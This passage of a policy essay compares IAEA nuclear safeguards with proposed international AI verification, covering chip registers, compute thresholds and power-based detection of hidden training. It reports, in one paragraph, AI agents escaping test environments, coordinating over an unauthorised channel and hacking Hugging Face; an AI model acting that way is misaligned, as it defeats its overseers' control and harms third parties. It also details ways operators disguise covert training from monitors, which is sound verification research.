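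Iran's case shows that the process can work for a time. An exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002, and inspectors confirmed violations. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and sanctions followed. After long negotiations, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme and admit more inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the limits at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, but complied less as American sanctions tightened. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed several of them later that month.

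In three of these four cases, the first clear warning came from outside the agency, through a war, an air strike and an exile group. An AI agency would probably depend just as much on defectors, employees and foreign intelligence services, and its founders would have to decide whether inspectors could act on their tips. In the fourth case, North Korea, the inspectors' own analysis was good enough, but the Security Council did little with it.

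All four states also lacked a veto. The IAEA has never reported a permanent member of the Security Council for a breach, and the NPT doesn't oblige those members to accept safeguards. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, both permanent members. If an AI agency copied the IAEA's procedure, the accused government could veto action against itself. Baruch saw this problem in 1946, and his solution was one of the main reasons the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

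### The case that the model does not fit

Afina and Lewis made the best-known case against the comparison in a June 2023 article for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They conclude that nuclear-style safeguards would not work for AI, and their main argument is that those safeguards rely on controlling physical materials. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can measure, so governments can stop a country from getting the bomb by controlling these materials. AI is mostly software with countless ordinary uses, and anyone can copy a model once its developer releases it openly.

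This argument is strong for finished models but weaker for training new ones, which takes large numbers of chips that inspectors could count. Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training can require supercomputers and heavy investment, but they give more weight to how widely people use the resulting models.

Afina and Lewis also make nuclear inspection sound easier than it has been. They write that routine inspections can pick up the tiniest traces and expose secret work. Routine inspections failed to do this in Iraq, and in Syria inspectors took their samples after Israel had shown them where to look. Afina and Lewis do count Iraq as a failure, but they say that in every other case except North Korea the agency contributed significantly to reversing the violation. That is hard to say of Syria, where Israel destroyed the reactor before any inspector saw it.

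Their remaining argument was that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, whereas in 2023 there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. They worried that talk of extinction was distracting from harms that AI was already doing, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. They preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration for products, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments, and a scientific panel for international work.

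The UN has since created such a body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and its work has weakened this part of their case. In September 2026 the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, summarises the finding. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical, though the incident does not prove that AI could destroy humanity. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

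### The case for using parts of it

Röhrlich disputes the idea that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where to draw that line. Iran's enrichment programme fits her description, since the NPT does not forbid enrichment and governments have argued for two decades about how much is too much. States negotiated the line and adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. If she is right, an AI agency doesn't have to wait for a perfect scientific test of what makes a model dangerous.

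She also reports the common objection that governments controlled the risky nuclear technology of the 1950s, whereas companies lead in AI. This is a less serious problem for inspection than it seems, because the IAEA makes its agreements with states, which must then require private power companies to admit inspectors. Governments could require the same of AI companies. But private ownership makes it harder to imagine anyone handing frontier models to an international laboratory.

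Wasil is more cautious than Röhrlich about what such an agency could achieve. He wants to keep the IAEA's inspection, standard-setting and emergency work, but warns against expecting it to punish anyone, because enforcement depends on the great powers. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect states to comply forever, so he argues that an AI agreement should aim to give a joint laboratory time to learn how to control advanced systems, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. By that standard, the North Korean case looks less like a complete failure, since the 1994 deal held back plutonium production for several years. But delay helps only if people use it well, and in North Korea nobody found a lasting settlement.

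### Twelve years and a shared fear

The IAEA's history also suggests that an AI agency might come too late. The IAEA was founded 12 years after Hiroshima, and another 13 years passed before the NPT made safeguards compulsory for most members. The number of countries with nuclear weapons rose from one in 1945 to three by 1957 and five by 1970.

Politics caused most of this delay. Once Eisenhower had made a proposal that the Soviet Union could accept, states brought the statute into force in less than four years. An AI agency could start sooner if the United States and China both wanted it, but even the IAEA's normal pace may be too slow. The Board took three and a half years after the exposure of Iran's secret sites to report Iran to the Security Council. About as much time passed between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and the break-in at Hugging Face. If an AI agency took that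 long to handle a complaint about a model, the developer might have replaced the model several times before the agency reached a verdict.

Critics add that the IAEA grew out of a shared fear, and that AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima. Wasil takes this seriously, citing scholars who think the agency needed agreement on what the danger was and whether it was credible. Röhrlich says it is too simple to claim that Hiroshima shocked leaders into action. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop the spread of the bomb, and the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as AI's does to governments today.

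The dates support her argument. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when the fear was fresh, and states created the agency a decade later, after Eisenhower had offered them reactors and fuel. Fear may be necessary for an agreement, but it was not enough in the nuclear case, and governments joined partly because they expected to benefit.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

By September 2026 many governments were worried about AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speakers in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. On 23 September France, then president of the Security Council, brought ministers together to discuss frontier AI. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council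 Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The 2026 meeting was the first to concentrate on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that the Council should take up the subject because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that the international community had to regulate AI as it had the atom. The company leaders who spoke made less ambitious proposals than OpenAI had in 2023. Altman asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments and technical experts. His requests, as listed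 in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), do not include an international inspectorate. Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, and to work out how to verify what models can do.

The United States refused even a modest new institution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports.

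China's position is less clear. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But at the Council its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models. Afina and Lewis had pointed out that open models would be the hardest for an inspectorate to control.

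The US and China have made some progress on emergencies. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue that month, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). By October the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. The closest nuclear counterpart to that deal is the duty states accepted after Chernobyl to report accidents, which does not give inspectors the right to enter a building.

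Guterres, who supported an IAEA-like agency in 2023, now calls for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He told the Council on 24 November that credible, independent oversight should back it, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year and suggests starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. His term ends in December 2026, so the work will fall to his successor.

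Ivonne A-Baki, one of the eight candidates for UN secretary-general in September, called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Tonga nominated A-Baki, who is an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat. In Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of an AFP interview, she says that the United States and China must reach an agreement on AI to protect humanity, and cites her friendship with Trump as an advantage. She does not say whether she wants inspectors, a ban or shared ownership. She admits that the Security Council is paralysed, but does not commit to trying to change which five countries hold the veto.

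## Counting computing power as inspectors count nuclear material

Much of the work of IAEA inspectors is nuclear material accounting. As Baker describes, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check the figures with their own measurements. Several AI proposals would track computing power in the same way, using registers of chips.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

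The operator of a nuclear plant records everything that comes in and goes out, and takes stock at regular intervals. Inspectors then compare what the plant should hold with what it does hold:

unaccounted difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If the operator measures 88.5 kg, the difference is 1.5 kg. This doesn't prove theft, because scales are imperfect and some plutonium sticks to pipes or ends up in waste.

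To decide how large a difference matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency also sets targets for how soon inspectors should notice a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The basic targets are one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

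These targets are easiest to meet where the material comes in countable pieces. At a power station, inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies, and the difference between the count and the records should be zero. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, is much harder to check because its operator has to measure liquids and powders. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, inspectors need a measurement error (one standard deviation) of no more than about 2.4 kg. A large plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error over the year would be 80 kg, and inspectors could then detect only a loss of more than 260 kg with the same reliability.

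Japan had this problem at its Tokai reprocessing plant. In 2003 it announced that over 25 years the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected. It attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay, but 59 kg, about seven significant quantities, remained unexplained. The IAEA found no sign that Japan had diverted any of it. Inspectors can't settle such cases from the books alone, so they also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent stocktaking.

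### The chip register in the draft superintelligence agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the fullest attempt to write such accounts for AI. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, it sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations. To stop developers from using low-precision arithmetic to reduce their count, the draft counts operations either as they run or converted to a standard 16-bit format, whichever gives the higher total.

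| Nuclear accounting | Counterpart in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Declared stock of nuclear material | Register of every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, with locations and serial numbers |
| Measured receipts and shipments | 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and tracking of new chips from the factory |
| Unaccounted difference | Missing chips, or computation that the operator did not declare |
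| Significant quantity | 10^24 operations for a training run |

Governments would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit the register. They would then have to update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Any factory that the agreement's technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

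The draft would also require a developer to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation before starting a training run above 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could demand copies of the model during training.

The limit of 16 chips for unregistered clusters follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently with 8-bit numbers, would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore do some training that needs approval, but it is unlikely to complete a forbidden run.

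By the same arithmetic, a larger hidden cluster of about 130 H100s, which would have cost some $4 million in 2025, could reach 10^24 operations in the 90 days between updates of the register. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 might be quite difficult to find. To catch a cluster of 130, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers.

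### A worked example

From October 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The size of such a run in chips is easy to estimate. Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, and assume that it achieves 40% of that in practice:

- One chip does 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.
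- A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.
- A developer who wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips.

A site with 29,000 chips is hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the same model would need:

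| Years of threefold gains | Operations | Chip-days | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 960,000 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 320,000 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 107,000 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 36,000 | 360 |

After one year, the run would no longer be reportable under a fixed threshold of 10^26. After three, it would fit into a cluster that intelligence services might miss, and a few months into the fifth year it would fall below even the threshold for the draft agreement's ban. The table leaves out improvements in chips, which would further reduce the numbers in the last two columns.

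### Where chips resemble uranium

The comparison works best for the equipment, because its supply chain is narrow. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processor chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines used to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks may not last. For now, an inspectorate could follow new chips from a small number of factories, much as the IAEA follows uranium through enrichment and fuel plants.

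Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium. Like fuel assemblies, they are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector who finds 28,990 chips where the register lists 29,000 knows that ten are missing. Baker's rough estimate is that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres.

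Even after accounting for every chip, an inspector cannot tell what the chips have been used for. Work with uranium leaves traces, as it did in Syria, but a chip used in a forbidden run last month looks the same as one that was not. Somebody has to record the computation while it happens, and until chips can keep trustworthy records themselves, inspectors will need other ways to check what the operator tells them.

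### Where the comparison fails

The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics and the designer's skill, and the official figure of 8 kg is partly a convention. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and critics have argued since the 1990s that a good designer needs much less than 8 kg. Still, nobody expects the amount to fall by two-thirds every year. The number of training operations needed for a given capability is not that stable. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use computation as a stand-in.

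Progress can also come in jumps. According to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could make a threshold obsolete before the technical body noticed. A method of building AI that did not depend on large numbers of chips would make the register much less useful.

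Developers can also make a model more capable after training by using more computation to let it work on a problem for longer, as OpenAI has done since its o-series of reasoning models in 2024. The draft agreement allows existing models to keep running because Scher and colleagues want to preserve the models' economic benefits. They concede that if a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would have to control its use as well, with more invasive measures. Any scheme that counts only training therefore has a serious weakness, because an inspector could confirm that every chip in a data centre was running an approved model and still not know what the model was being asked to do.

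Finished models cause a further problem because people can copy them. An inventory can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium, but not the copying of a model, because the original stays where it was. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot get these back. They propose the lower ceiling on further training instead, since it would at least stop people from improving the copies on a large scale.

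### Lower thresholds and a ban on research

The usual answer to rising efficiency is to lower the threshold over time. Baker recommended in 2023 that governments update compute thresholds so that they keep covering high-risk development as algorithms improve. The draft agreement would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately, for 30 days, if delay would create a security risk. After that the change would need approval from the council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. The runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would also give the technical body some warning, because its staff could see how capable the models were becoming.

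Lower thresholds would help for only a few years. If efficiency tripled every year, the technical body would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^22 operations in a little over four years to hold capability constant. But 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in a week, so the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall too. Eventually inspectors would be looking for ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion and say that only a draconian verification regime could survive such a trend for long.

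Scher and colleagues want to ban research that makes training more efficient. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on an official list, and governments would forbid work on better ones. If the ban succeeded, it would hold the thresholds steady, but it would take the agreement well beyond accounting. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to look for forbidden research through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues call this part of their plan unfortunate but necessary. Nuclear accounting supports it less than any other part, because the IAEA's accounts cover only material.

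### Telling training from other work by its power use

Even if every chip is registered, inspectors must still check what the chips are doing. Power use is a promising clue because computing requires electricity. During large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. When chips run a finished model, which is called inference, they handle separate requests and have no such common rhythm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, the data centre's power demand jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. Scher and Thiergart also suspect that a developer could disguise this signal cheaply. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well such disguises work.

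*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. They then devised 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested the classifier on each kind without first showing it examples. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more for 15 of them but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. A government could not rely on this method alone, because the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need protection against false reports.

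An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing, including an idle chip. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

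Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training in three of the four tests. The exception was a method that makes small, quick updates to a few added parameters and hides them among stretches of inference. The classifier detected this 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to flag the dip in power raised the figure to at least 98%, though a cheater could presumably try to hide the dip as well.

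Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learns only the work the operator has declared and flags everything else. On a day of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A cheater would find this harder to evade than a detector taught to recognize training, because hidden work has to look like one particular permitted task.

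The weak point is the original recording of permitted work. If an operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to accept training. Kimpson used 340 five-second stretches of permitted work to set the alarm level, and adding 18 stretches of training made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. The equivalent in nuclear accounting is a false opening inventory like North Korea's in 1992, except that past computation leaves no samples for inspectors to analyse.

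Inspectors may not get close enough to attach a probe to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a meter on the power supply to a whole facility that needs to take only two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight disguises, only large variations in the amount of work per training step seriously weakened detection. The most effective version of this disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the meter still caught 87% of runs over a full day.

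In small experiments, this disguise made learning less efficient, so the developer needed 93% more computation to get an equally good model. If the same held for large models, the run in the worked example would take 56,000 chips instead of 29,000. This suggests that cheating would take more computation than Scher and Thiergart had feared. But Kimpson and colleagues did not test training that abandons the common rhythm, or batteries large enough to smooth the facility's power demand. They have not yet tried the detection method on a real data centre either, and they warn that some innocent workloads have a similar rhythm.

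### How much computation a power meter can miss

Where a data centre may only run finished models, inspectors need only recognise training, because any training there is a violation. If the operator may train up to a limit, they also need to know how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a power meter could miss. Their figure is the closest AI equivalent of the unaccounted difference in nuclear material.

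The difficulty is that operations do not all cost the same energy. The cost depends on the number format, the data and the speed of the chip's clock. An operator can do the declared work cheaply, claim that it was expensive, and spend the energy saved on something else:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy cost of declared work + uncertainty in the chip's idle energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of one hidden operation

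The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the worst case came when declared work used 42% of capacity. The meter then could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a theoretical ceiling, but in a real test on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run might.

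Inspectors can lower the ceiling on hidden work with further checks. If they rerun the declared work on their own chips, the ceiling falls to 34% of capacity, but this works only if they know the clock speed of the operator's chips, and no method of checking the speed is ready for use. If they also assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model, the ceiling falls to 7.1%. It falls to 5.9% if they also account for a busy chip never being cold.

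Even 6% of a large facility's computing power is a lot. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and do not claim that their figures apply to whole data centres. But if the best figure did, a site with 29,000 chips could hide the work of about 1,700, enough to reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in 17 days. Large reprocessing plants present the same difficulty, because a small percentage of the nuclear material passing through them is enough for a bomb. The IAEA therefore adds seals, cameras and visits to its measurements, and the draft agreement similarly provides for on-site inspectors, cameras and reruns of declared work. If those checks still left too much doubt, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

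## Inspections, secrets and how much doubt is acceptable

On-site inspections and reruns of declared work could settle much of the doubt that a power meter leaves, but they would also show outsiders more of what a data centre does. Weapons negotiators have long had the same problem, because access that lets a rival confirm that a state is keeping its promise usually also reveals other things, some of which would be useful in a war.

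### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals would usually both be better off if they agreed to skip the race. Fear of cheating seems to explain why they rarely do, but a state can remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it likes. Coe and Vaynman, who are political scientists, argue that states refuse because of what else the visitors would see. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Their argument has five steps:

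1. A state could build weapons in secret. Its rival will make concessions only if it is likely enough to catch any cheating.
2. If the rival's spies and satellites can do this alone, the two can make a deal without inspectors.
3. If they cannot, the state has to open up, for example by admitting inspectors or handing over data. The more it opens up, the likelier the rival is to catch it cheating.
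4. Opening up also reveals weak defences, the location of targets and other secrets. Past a certain point, the rival would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping to the deal.
5. A deal is therefore possible only if the least access that deters cheating is no more than the most access that is safe to give. Otherwise no level of inspection works.

Coe and Vaynman put this into a mathematical model. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a state will not cheat if:

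value of the deal × [chance of success + (1 − chance of success) × chance of detection] ≥ chance of success × value of the new weapons − cost of trying

A higher chance of success also raises the expected loss from cheating, because new weapons become visible once finished and end the deal. Suppose the deal is worth 10 units, the weapons are worth 20 and the attempt costs 1. If a secret programme has a 20% chance of success each year, inspectors need a 12.5% chance of detecting it to deter it. If it has a 40% chance, they need 50%. If any access giving more than a 30% chance of detection would expose too many secrets, a deal is possible only in the first case.

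After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from coups, which the United States was encouraging. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these places, which American officials took as a sign of guilt.

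Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited battleships without any inspectors, because nobody could hide a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspection. Britain objected to inspection partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks were.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that secrecy was the decisive obstacle in all of them, because states that don't want a limit also have good reason to raise concerns about spying.

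### A data centre with three kinds of work

A hypothetical data centre with 29,000 chips runs a commercial chatbot, simulates proteins for universities and analyses intercepted messages for the defence ministry. An agreement forbids undeclared training runs above 10^24 operations. Inspectors can examine the commercial and scientific work if the owners can protect their trade secrets. But the ministry uses a tenth of the chips and bars inspectors from examining them. Those 2,900 chips could complete a forbidden run in about ten days.

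If the ministry opens its part, the inspectors learn much more than whether it is training a model. Daley says they might ask for information on chip inventories, the connections between chips, how heavily the operator uses them, network traffic and the workload itself. A rival could use this information to work out how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its armed forces.

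Coe and Vaynman's account suggests moving the military work elsewhere. The commercial site would then hold fewer unrelated secrets, so opening it to inspectors would be less dangerous. But the new military site would be the obvious place to cheat, so the parties would have to limit the chips there or accept the risk.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how far a technology's civilian uses complicate arms-control agreements. Daley draws on its comparison of missile silos, which satellites can see and which have no civilian use, with biotechnology, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary industry. A data centre is also easy to see from outside, but it is hard to tell whether the work inside is civilian or military.

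Baker is more hopeful, because states have accepted similar exposure before. Nearly all have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. But until engineers can inspect chips without exposing secrets, these precedents only support disclosing where data centres are, not what is inside them.

### Three inspections or seven

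In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air or the sea, but underground tests produced seismic waves that looked much like those of earthquakes. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected that they wanted to send in spies.

The two sides had been bargaining over the yearly number of visits since 1960, as TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) show:

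| Date | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

A misunderstanding made matters worse. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had said two to four visits would be enough, while the negotiator insisted he had mentioned only eight to ten. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that President Kennedy would have considered six or even five. Khrushchev withdrew his offer altogether in July, according to a U.S. State Department record of the Moscow talks. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

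The American demand for 20 visits began with a technical plan to inspect a sample of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union each year. Burr and Montford put the sample at 20%, while Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, put it at 30%. Those percentages imply that the Americans expected roughly 70 to 100 unidentified tremors a year. By August 1962, better data had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 15 a year above the threshold size the Americans had earlier proposed. The same sampling rule would have given between two and five visits, close to what Khrushchev offered. The Americans had by then decided to cover smaller tests as well, which meant more tremors to check, but no calculation led to seven visits rather than five.

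Daley uses the episode to explain the work of Nancy Gallagher, whose dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), covers the test-ban talks. She argues that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Scientists can say how small an explosion their instruments will detect and how often the instruments will give a false alarm, but politicians have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can exploit any doubt that is left.

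In 1959, the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a state could muffle a nuclear test as much as 300-fold by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The physics was sound, but a government panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. Richards and Zavales report that when the United States planned a cavity for a small test explosion, it expected to need a year and $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity. Supporters of a test ban could therefore answer opponents who cited the theory by pointing out how difficult such cheating would be.

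American negotiators later tried to define an acceptable standard. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, Paul Nitze said in the 1980s that verification was effective if it revealed a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. This test is sensible, but it still requires someone to judge which violations are significant.

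Coe and Vaynman would explain 1963 differently. They think domestic quarrels over verification arise because states will not allow enough access to satisfy each other's hawks. Khrushchev's memoirs support them, saying that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". But Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests from abroad as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. If secrecy had been the only obstacle, a full ban should have followed soon after, yet states did not adopt one until 1996. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had also wanted to keep testing to stay ahead, a motive that better instruments could not remove.

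### Do the problems feed one another?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argued in August 2026 that AI would make these difficulties reinforce each other. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. This leaves doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents in the other country use to demand stricter checks. Those checks need more access, which increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds this up because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the same records. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better systems.

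Each step is plausible, and Daley claims only that stronger monitoring *can* make agreement harder. Better software lets inspectors confirm compliance with less access, but it also reduces how much access a state can safely give. Agreement becomes harder only if the second effect is larger, and Daley offers no evidence about which is larger. In the test-ban talks, new data sometimes raised American demands and sometimes lowered them. Data from the 1958 tests and Latter's cavity theory made the Americans more suspicious in 1959, while better earthquake records helped them accept fewer visits after 1962.

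A state that demands more access usually has to grant the same access in return, which gives it a reason to limit its demands. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials later realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit American weapons plants, and settled for less access.

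The loop is most convincing where Daley discusses the pace of AI. Seismologists had years to agree on what their instruments could do, and the size of a nuclear explosion meant the same thing in 1963 as in 1958. A compute threshold, by contrast, can become obsolete in a year or two, and each revision would give opponents another chance to call the agreement unverifiable.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning the host can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cryptographic methods might help. The other remedy is to have a jointly trusted panel test possible ways of cheating and publish how uncertain its results are, without publishing instructions for cheating. Daley admits that some secrets would leak anyway and that the decision would still be political even with a panel.

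### Covering the computers

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for protecting secrets during an inspection. Under its *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an inspected state must give inspectors as much access as it can, but it may "manage" that access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for listed substances. It can also let inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing forbidden is there, for instance by lifting part of a cover.

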